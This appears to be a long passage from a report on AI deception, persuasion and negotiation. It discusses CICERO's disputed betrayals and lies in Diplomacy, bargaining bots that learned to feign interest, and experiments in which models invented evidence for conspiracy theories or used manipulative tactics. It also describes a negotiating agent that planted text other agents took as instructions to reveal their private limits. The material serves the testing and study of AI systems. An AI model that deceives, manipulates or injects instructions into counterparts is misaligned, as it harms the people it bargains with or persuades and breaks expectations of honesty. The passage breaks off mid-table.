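Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues found several exchanges in the published game records that seemed to contradict this. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England against any invasion there. When England believed the promise, CICERO let Germany know that the attack could begin. In another game, CICERO was offline for ten minutes, and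 when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

On Reddit in December 2022, Noam Brown of the CICERO team wrote that CICERO always gives its language model the move it actually intends to make, though it may withhold details from a player it plans to attack. Andrew Goff, the team's Diplomacy expert, said there that it "lied" only by accident, because its messages matched its plan when it sent them and it later changed the plan. Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan cannot explain the North Sea case, since CICERO had arranged the attack with Germany before it reassured England.

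CICERO's success at Diplomacy is, by itself, weak evidence that it was dishonest. Park told Courthouse News that a claim of honesty seemed suspicious for an agent that had done so well, but the CICERO team pointed out that the best human players seldom lie, because they need others to trust them. The way CICERO chooses its moves is better evidence of whether it was honest.

CICERO's training favoured honesty. When the researchers prepared the model that labels human messages with intents, they removed the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies, judged by how likely someone was to complain on the next turn that the player had lied. But little in the design makes CICERO keep its word. For each possible move, it adds the expected score to 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation, and it chooses the move with the highest sum.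 Suppose people would make the promised move half the time and another move 5% of the time. CICERO would switch to the other move for a gain of about 0.7% of the total score, because 0.003 × ln(0.50/0.05) is about 0.007. Bakhtin and colleagues deliberately set the 0.003 weight low so that CICERO could deviate when the usual human move was poor.

The planner controls what CICERO says about the current turn, but CICERO's statements about later turns draw on a model that imitates people, some of whom were lying. In a test, the filter for messages that contradict CICERO's intent caught only 65% of them. Another filter, which protects CICERO's score, removes honest warnings of an attack but allows friendly chat. None of the intents covered small talk, so CICERO's mention of a girlfriend was probably an imitation of the excuses that human players give.

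The two sides are partly answering different questions. The CICERO team described what the agent planned when it wrote each message. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Their definition suits a release decision better, because an ally misled into leaving a border undefended suffers the same loss whether or not the agent intended to mislead. But Park and colleagues selected striking examples and didn't estimate how common such cases were.

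Wongkamjan and colleagues compared how often CICERO and human players broke commitments in the game Diplomacy. CICERO did so in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. The comparison is rough because about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were false alarms. CICERO did deceive people, but probably less often than human players do. Yet players suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people.

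A developer can also make promises binding. In the 2022 DeepMind study *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Diplomacy agents used a fixed protocol to agree on joint plans, which the researchers treated as binding contracts. Outside a game, this would need a system that checks an agent's actions against its earlier messages, and CICERO had no such system.

Meta's openness made this dispute possible. Park and colleagues found the North Sea exchange because Meta had published the transcripts, and Wongkamjan and colleagues could test CICERO because they had its code and weights. If Meta had published only the paper, the public would have had little evidence for checking its description of CICERO as honest.

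### Poker and the 2017 bargaining bots

Noam Brown had also helped make the opposite decision, to withhold an agent's code. In 2019 he and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University presented Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker. Pluribus doesn't use language, but it bluffs by betting on weak hands, which Park and colleagues count as learned deception. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money, and they judged that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefits. They did publish pseudocode, an outline of the main algorithms that programmers can follow. Training Pluribus had cost only about $150 at cloud computing prices, so a capable team could have built something similar. Withholding the code mainly stopped people who couldn't do that themselves, probably including most of those who might have cheated at online poker.

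Facebook published the code for its 2017 bargaining bots, which negotiated over a few objects, such as books, hats and balls, so little was at stake. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided up such objects, with each person given a private value for each object. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate these conversations and then rewarded them for getting good deals. Some of the bots learned to feign interest in an object that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. The researchers had not programmed this, and they reported that the bots had "learnt to deceive".

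When Facebook's negotiating bots trained against each other, their English could drift into repetitive gibberish. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they mixed in more training on human conversations to keep the English readable. The bots became famous through news reports that wrongly claimed Facebook had shut them down for inventing a secret language.

Across the three projects, the ability to deceive doesn't seem to have decided what the developers published. They released both agents that could mislead people in words, but withheld the code of Pluribus, which only placed bets. The difference was how directly someone could profit. A cheat with a working copy of Pluribus could have taken money from strangers immediately, whereas someone who secretly ran CICERO on webDiplomacy could win only a better ranking. Asking who could profit immediately is a sensible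 test for a game agent, because its uses are much easier to list than those of a general model that can bargain over rent, debt or votes.

### From a game agent to a general model

No one has publicly linked CICERO to a fraud or an influence operation, but that is weak evidence that releasing a persuasive general model would be safe. CICERO's intents consist of orders to armies and fleets, and its planner needs a Diplomacy board. To make it sell insurance, someone would have to replace the planner, define what counts as a good outcome, and collect thousands of sales conversations. Anyone looking for a tool to deceive people also had little reason to use CICERO, because eight days after Meta announced it, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could already write a sales pitch or a scam email.

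Diplomacy players have agreed to a game in which others may lie to them, and the most they can lose is the game. They know who their rivals are and what those rivals want. A tenant bargaining with a landlord's agent may not know any of this, so the rate of deception that is acceptable in Diplomacy is a poor guide to what is acceptable in a real negotiation.

Researchers have later used CICERO to protect people from deception, as well as to test its honesty. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) takes the part of CICERO that estimates the value of a position and uses it to detect proposals that are likely to be deceptive. ALLAN-DIP's version can advise a human player by suggesting messages and moves and predicting what opponents will do. A laboratory that released a general negotiator could reasonably hope for similar work, though the same adviser would also help a player who wanted to deceive others.

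According to Brown, the CICERO team had thought it might take ten years to build an agent that could play the full game in natural language, but they succeeded much sooner. A laboratory that keeps a model private to give others time to prepare should therefore expect its estimate of that time to be unreliable.

By December 2025 a developer could add Diplomacy training to a general model in four days. GoodStartLabs' *Diplomacy RL* is a small set of extra weights for Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. GoodStartLabs trained it for 95 hours to play France against six copies of another company's model, Grok 4 Fast. Its average holding rose from 3.9 supply centres to 4.9. The reward counted supply centres and gave a small bonus for each message sent during the main phase of a turn, with no penalty for breaking a promise. By contrast, CICERO's builders had tried to tie its messages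 to its plans. The extra weights are on Hugging Face, and the underlying model can also discuss subjects outside the game, such as rent or politics. GoodStartLabs had no separate test, so its figures show improvement only against the opponents used in training. It is unknown whether the model also became better at bargaining with people, or at anything outside the game.

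## Testing how far a system can persuade and manipulate people

CICERO won at Diplomacy without being very persuasive, and a chatbot can write fluent arguments that change nobody's mind. A laboratory therefore has to measure how persuasive its system is by asking people what they think before and after they talk to it.

### The standard experiment

Researchers first ask participants how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each participant to talk to the persuader or join a control group, and afterwards ask everyone the same question again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, even in ways the researchers never measured.

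Random assignment can also show which features of a system matter. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers randomly varied the model, its rhetorical strategy, whether it had the participant's personal details, and whether people talked with it or only read a message.

Over six days in July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Some people got no warning, while others saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

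| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 51.3 | 63.9 | +12.6 |
| Warned of the chatbot's aim | 49.3 | 55.6 | +6.3 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 8.3 | 6.3 |

Comparing the changes in people's answers with and without the warning gives a reduction in persuasion of 6.3 points. Asking only afterwards would have given 8.3 points, because the answers already differed by 2 points at the start. The researchers' statistical model, which also allows for differences among the 60 policies, gives a reduction of 6.8 points. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 4.4 to 9.2.

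These figures measure the effect of the warning, not of the chatbot, because everyone in the experiment talked to the persuasive chatbot, including the group the researchers called the control. To isolate the chatbot's effect, the researchers would have needed a group that talked about something else. For example, if that group had moved up by 1 point, the chatbot's effect without a warning would have been 12.6 − 1, or 11.6 points.

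People can shift their answers just because they have thought about a subject or used a chatbot. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted with the AI about travel, because half of the twelve test topics concerned chatbots and using one might change people's views of them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues instead had the control group record a short statement of their own views, so that they also thought about the subject.

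### AI against skilled human persuaders

The 12-point figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments to find out, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either a person or an AI model, and weren't told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

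The AI side consisted of six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which were told to persuade by providing information. The human side ranged from ordinary online workers to world debating champions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | No preparation, £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
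| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | About 3 hours of practice, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues, about 8 hours of paid research, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead, £140 an hour, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

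The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The coached debaters' row compares them only with AI conversations in the same experiment, while the other rows pool AI's results from three experiments. On that same-experiment comparison, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, rather than 4.6. The researchers also estimated an effect for each of 275 people in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

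AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one. The AI models averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI models to the debaters' speed and length, their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limited models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and participants mostly could not tell who was making things up.

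This experiment can't show whether speed or length mattered more, because the researchers changed both at once. Someone running a text campaign would have little reason to limit either, except perhaps to make the AI pass for a person. A phone call might be different, since neither side can talk five times as fast as the other, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text.

The fourth experiment measured donations, because moving a slider to report an opinion costs people nothing. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave an average of 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude. The sums were small, but the result shows that AI's lead extends from opinion ratings to donations.

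Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the people from the donation experiment got another £1 to share, the earlier conversations made no detectable difference. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

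The setting probably made both the AI and the human persuaders seem more effective than they would be elsewhere, since participants were paid to stay for a conversation that most people would ignore if it came from an unknown number. It also put the human persuaders at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing until the other person had replied. All of them were strangers to the participants. A friend or a family doctor might do much better than a debater, and perhaps better than AI.

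### Advertisements, rival models and instructions

Political campaigns rely more on advertisements than on champion debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares AI conversations with campaign videos. The researchers tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments, in August and November 2025. They report the change in the share of people who take a position, so their figures are not comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

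Talking to AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points over the control group, while a campaign video advertisement raised it by 13.5. A technical fault left the minimum wage advertisement blank, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. The resulting comparison was 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for AI. The November experiment included no advertisement.

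Only one comparison between AI conversations and advertising randomly assigned participants within a single experiment. It covered one issue and one 43-second video, while the AI conversations could last more than eight minutes. This is good evidence that a conversation can persuade a willing participant more than a short advertisement can. It is weaker evidence about a whole campaign, because an advertisement also reaches people who would never start a conversation.

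Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and Grok 4 the least. In the November experiment, the average effect was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. But these averages combine two sets of instructions, and the choice of instructions mattered as much as the choice of model.

| Model | Effect with a plain instruction to persuade | Effect with an instruction to use information |
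|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The information instruction came from the 2025 study of persuasion levers, where it was the most effective of eight strategies. A laboratory that tested GPT-5 with only that instruction would have found about half the effect that a plainer instruction produced. Each estimate has a margin of error of several points, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1 had shown a similar, smaller drop in August, so the pattern is probably real. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean bringing out what a model can do. A low score after little elicitation may mean only that the testers chose the wrong instructions.

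Chen and colleagues also cast some doubt on the idea that information explains AI's success. They had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics, and found that conversations with more named sources and statistics didn't change opinions more. Suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were associated with larger changes. This doesn't flatly contradict the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues, who counted all checkable claims and compared groups of persuaders, not single conversations. Neither team randomly assigned the number of claims or the tactics, so these associations may not be causal. For example, a model may well suggest calling a representative mainly to people it has already persuaded.

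A model can shift people's opinions even when its instructions give it no side to take. Frantzi and colleagues had people talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some versions of the model had a position to defend, but none had instructions to persuade anyone. The versions defending each position moved opinions in the expected direction, and the version with no assigned position moved people towards feminism. A laboratory therefore can't treat its model's default behaviour as neutral. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone. This affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far they changed their minds, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to detect influence.

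### Manipulative tactics and their results

Whether a model persuaded people honestly depends on its methods, which none of these effects reveals. Evaluators therefore distinguish efficacy, which is how much a model changes people, from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind, which has a threshold for harmful manipulation in its safety framework, measured both for Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues describe the nine experiments, in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, finance or health.

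In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. Some then talked to a model secretly instructed to favour one fund and to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model with the same secret goal but instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation. A comparison group read cards that favoured one fund. Afterwards everyone divided the money again and could stake what they believed was a real bonus on their choice. The policy experiments ended with a petition and a donation, and the health experiments offered a trial of a food supplement. The researchers invented the funds, charities and supplements so that nobody could come to real harm.

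To measure Gemini's propensity to manipulate, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the secret goal and no such instruction.

More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed beliefs and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, but the results don't show a difference between the two versions. In finance and health, the manipulative version did better on only some measures.

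Part of the reason may be that some tactics put people off. In the policy conversations, people changed less in the intended direction when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to guilt because someone was already resisting. Ordinary argument may also have produced most of the change in both versions, with the tactics adding little. A low count of manipulative replies is therefore not evidence of weak influence. But a laboratory shouldn't dismiss a high count just because the tactics failed, since failed manipulation is still a process harm.

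The model's influence also varied by subject, and was greatest over financial choices and least over health choices. In one health comparison, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who read the cards. Gemini's safeguards on medical subjects may have made it dull, and participants did find it repetitive. The health cards, which took the form of reviews by other users, may also have been more convincing than the cards in the other experiments, which would partly explain the model's weak result.

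Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a clear difference. Participants in India were more willing to sign up or pay in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A test that recorded only beliefs would not have detected this greater willingness to act.

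### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether true claims are easier to argue, as some people who worry about AI persuasion hope. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

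The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had trained not to refuse. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, so arguing for the truth gave no clear advantage on average. Standard GPT-4o produced nearly the same results because it also hardly ever refused. These figures compare beliefs before and after the conversation. Instead of using a control group, the researchers relied on earlier experiments in which people who talked to an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

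Large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it, which the averages don't show. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting one moved only 7% that far. Promotion more often left people thinking the theory might have some truth to it.

Accuracy instructions and refusals affected the results much more. In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they allowed four newer models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers asked each model to promote a theory.

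| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained not to refuse | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
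| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of promotion by roughly two-thirds, but the model still argued against theories about as well as before. In some conversations it started by gathering accurate evidence for a theory and ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of standard GPT-4o's. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that gave a false impression, so a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find little to correct. For instance, a model could promote a theory about a secret vaccine programme by describing real medical scandals and leaving out the evidence against the theory.

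GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the request and argued against the theory, so people ended up believing it less. That is reassuring about GPT-5.2 as OpenAI hosted it, but it is little evidence of how well the model could promote a theory if it complied. That ability matters more for a model with published weights, because post-training can remove refusals. A developer that wants to know what others could do with its model must test a version that complies.

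In the first experiment, a second AI model rebutted each false claim straight after the conversation, and belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. However, that model had the full transcript and the person's attention, and a real manipulator wouldn't arrange for either.

Private belief also differed from what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok both raised belief by more than 20 points when they promoted a theory, but they raised the share who would post in its favour by less than 9 points, which could be chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public. An influence operation that needs followers to spread its message may gain less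 from a persuasive model than the belief scores suggest. A swindler does not face this obstacle, because he needs only one person's private belief.

### When AI can stand in for people

Experiments with thousands of participants are expensive, and letting a model try to swindle real people out of their savings is unethical. Many developers therefore use automated tests, in which the model tries to persuade another language model or a separate model scores its arguments. These tests are quick, cheap and repeatable, but they give conflicting results about which models are persuasive.

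In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one, the model tries to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist trying to get money out of a target who has $100. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

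The researchers measured agreement between each pair of tests with Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the gap between a model's positions on two tests and n is the number of models, then, ignoring ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average was 0.25. With fifteen models, that means a model's positions on two tests typically differ by about five places. For the five models that the researchers ran through their developers' services, a group that included the most capable models, the average was 0.00.

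Refusals explain some of this. Most tests give a model that refuses the same score as one that tries and fails. When Dementaviciute and colleagues left out refused attempts, average agreement rose to 0.34. They could detect only open refusals, and some models decline less openly. On a test of promoting false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright but scored low because it corrected the claim in 64% of its answers. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, refused to play the con artist in nearly every attempt. Its score on that test is therefore almost useless for judging what a swindler could do with the model after removing the refusals.

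The kind of task also seems to matter. The five tests of mostly honest persuasion agreed moderately with one another (0.56), and generally more capable models did better on most of them. The three tests of manipulation didn't agree with those five or with each other. This pattern is tentative because there were only eight tests, but it is a reason not to use a single score for persuasiveness.

A language model is most useful as a judge when it classifies text and researchers have checked its classifications against people's on the same kind of text. Costello and colleagues had five models rate each social media post, and in 87% of cases the combined rating agreed with a human coder about which side the post took. Akbulut and colleagues detected manipulative tactics with a model that had been checked against thousands of human labels, but only for policy conversations, so they didn't apply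 it to finance or health. Judging how persuasive a text would be is harder, though GPT-4o still agreed with 77% of people's verdicts on one of the nine tests.

Simulated people are a weaker substitute for real participants. In the meat test, the models' ranking depended on which of two simulated characters they faced, with a correlation of −0.30 between the two. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Researchers also can't check after six months whether a simulated person's shift from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale has lasted, because the language model has no lasting opinion to measure.

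A laboratory can reasonably use simulated people to compare versions of a model during development, to find out which requests the model refuses, and to look for dangerous behaviour that would be unethical to test on real people. If a simulated target hands over its $100, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many real people would do the same. The laboratory needs human participants to support any claim about the size of an effect on people.

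### What to put in the release file

People deciding on a release need more detail than a statement that a model "shifts opinions by 13 points". A useful entry based on Hackenburg and colleagues' work would say that paid volunteers talked with an AI by text for about 14 minutes, and that immediately afterwards agreement with ten British policies was 12.9 points higher than after a neutral chat. It would add that the difference was 1.9 points among those who answered again months later.

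The file should name at least one comparison group, and preferably two. Comparing the system with a neutral conversation measures its total effect. To measure what a release would add, the laboratory also needs to compare the system with the best alternative people already have. For an open release, that is the most persuasive model anyone can already download. Comparisons with human debaters and advertisements are informative, but they don't measure what a release would add.

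The record of elicitation effort should list every set of instructions the testers tried, including those they rejected, along with the length and speed of the replies and any extra training. It should report refusals separately from successes, and count cases where the model avoided the task without saying so as refusals. Laboratories have an advantage over outside researchers here because they can test a model before its final safety training. If the testers used only instructions, without extra training, the record should describe the result as a minimum, since someone with the model's weights could train it to persuade better.

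The laboratory should choose test domains based on how people are likely to use the system. A sales agent needs tests with money at stake, and a health assistant needs tests on health choices. Both should be tested in the countries where people will use them. The file should report manipulative tactics as well as changes in belief and behaviour, and it should list what nobody tested. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the subjects they left out, and a persuasive system may do the most damage in these areas. The responses of volunteers in a paid survey are a poor guide to how someone in a crisis would respond.

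Follow-up surveys need to be planned from the start. The file should give the date of each one and the share of participants who returned, because people annoyed by the experiment may be less willing to come back. Costello and colleagues were ethically required to correct the false claims immediately, so their experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. A laboratory can follow up people whom its system persuaded of something harmless or true, but it should say that the results may not carry over to falsehoods.

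Uncertainty matters most when a laboratory wants to report that its new model is no more persuasive than the old one. A small experiment will often find no clear difference between two models even when the true difference is large. Testers can decide beforehand how big a difference would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside that limit. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this for a label telling people they were talking to an AI. They set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction, and the 90% confidence interval for the label's effect ran from −2.0 to 2.1, so they could conclude that the label made practically no difference. With a tenth as many participants, the interval would have been about three times as wide, and they could not have ruled out a difference that mattered.

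## Testing negotiation and coalition-building

Conceding in a negotiation means giving something up, which changing an opinion usually doesn't require. A landlord can agree with everything a tenant's agent writes about damp in the bathroom and still refuse to lower the rent, because another tenant will pay the full amount. He can also make a counteroffer, wait a week or talk to someone else, so the agent has to plan for several rounds of replies.

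A system could persuade well and bargain badly, or the reverse. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports an experiment where language models bargained over supply contracts, with and without free conversation. Removing the conversation mostly didn't change who gained, so the models' advantages did not come only from their skill with language. Some OpenAI models, though, got better terms as sellers when they could talk.

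### A price negotiation in numbers

Suppose Maya is selling a used car to Tom. A dealer has offered her £4,000, so she won't accept less. Tom can buy a similar car elsewhere for £5,000, so he won't pay more. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price between the two leaves both better off than walking away. The £1,000 gap is the total surplus, the value a deal creates. Each side's surplus is the difference between the sale price and its reservation price, and its share is that difference divided by the total.

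| Price | Maya's surplus | Tom's surplus | Maya's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,200 | £200 | £800 | 20% |
| £4,500 | £500 | £500 | 50% |
| £4,700 | £700 | £300 | 70% |

Suppose Tom would pay up to £5,000 for something Maya is selling. If Maya's agent raises the price from £4,500 to £4,700, Tom pays only 4.4% more, but his gain falls by 40%, from £500 to £300. The agent might do this by arguing well or by inventing a rival buyer. Each side's share of the gains would be the same either way, so testers have to count false statements separately.

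An uneven split isn't always a sign of skill. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) draws on two classic results in bargaining theory. John Nash's solution from 1950 gives two people in equivalent positions half the surplus each. In Ariel Rubinstein's model from 1982, the sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with each round of delay. Let m and t be the fractions of the deal's value that Maya and Tom keep after one more round. If Maya makes the first offer, her share is

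(1 − t) / (1 − m × t)

If each round of delay leaves Maya with 90% of the deal's value and Tom, who needs the car for work, with 80%, her share is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. Even if both bargain perfectly, she gets the larger share because Tom is in a hurry. Testers should therefore put both sides under the same time pressure, or have the agents swap roles, before crediting either with skill.

Most deals involve more than a price. If Maya can easily deliver the car on Sunday and this saves Tom a £100 train journey, the delivery adds £100 to the total surplus. Negotiation researchers call this creating value, as opposed to claiming it. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other.

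### Three people and a majority vote

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla own a building together and must divide a £9,000 refund by majority vote. Any two can outvote the third. An equal split gives each £3,000, but Anna and Ben could agree to take £4,500 each and leave Carla nothing. Carla could then offer Ben £5,000 and keep £4,000, which would leave Anna with nothing.

When three people divide £9,000 and any two of them can agree to take it all, some pair can always do better by making a new deal. Each person belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' totals always add up to £18,000. At least one pair therefore gets £6,000 or less and would gain by taking the whole £9,000. The result depends on who makes the first credible offer, who believes whom, and when people stop looking for a better deal.

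A skilled coalition-builder can take advantage of this. Suppose Anna's agent tells Ben that Carla is about to accept £2,500, so Ben quickly agrees to £3,000. Anna gets £6,000 and Carla gets nothing. Ben gets as much as he would have from an equal split, and may feel that Anna's agent treated him well. Anna's extra £3,000 comes entirely from Carla, who may never have spoken to the agent. If testers questioned only the people the agent talked to, they would miss her loss.

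### Instructions and models

In February 2025 an MIT-led team held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations. The final version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

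The researchers scored each agent on the value it claimed, the value it created, the impression it left on the other side, and how quickly it reached agreement. They also had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals but claimed less value in them, while dominant agents claimed more in the deals they reached. Walkouts can outweigh better terms. An agent that takes 70% of the surplus but closes only half its negotiations averages 35%, while one that takes 50% and closes 80% averages 40%. One entrant told an agent to win by ruthless tactics, and so many counterparts walked away that it struggled to claim value.

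Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind that result, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with cold treatment. A tenant who would otherwise be homeless is in this position. A test in which everyone has a decent alternative could therefore understate how much a ruthless agent would take from the people it could hurt most.

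The overall winner had instructions to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left. The agent that claimed the most value put text in its messages that other agents mistook for instructions to reveal their private limits. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. This trick works only on machines, so the agent's score is weak evidence of how it would do against people, but the trick should worry anyone who plans to send an agent to bargain for them.

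Because every agent used the same model, the differences came from the instructions, which any customer of a hosted model can write. In Anthropic's office market, by contrast, employees who asked for hard bargaining did not get significantly better prices once the researchers adjusted for their higher asking prices. The results may differ because those employees' instructions came from interviews of less than ten minutes, whereas the competition's entrants had days to test and revise theirs.

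### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In Anthropic's market the choice of model mattered more. In two of the four versions of the market that the company ran at once, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12. Opus sold a folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another version of the market.

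Most people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 among people represented by Opus. Of the 28 participants who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find out whether an agent is taking too much. The participants were colleagues trading things they didn't need, so these results don't show what would happen with a loan or a lease.

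Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested larger gaps in ability, using simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller. The seller knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. To measure the cost of using a weak agent, the researchers compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, with the price reached when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides as the baseline.

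| Buyer | Seller | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | +1.1% |
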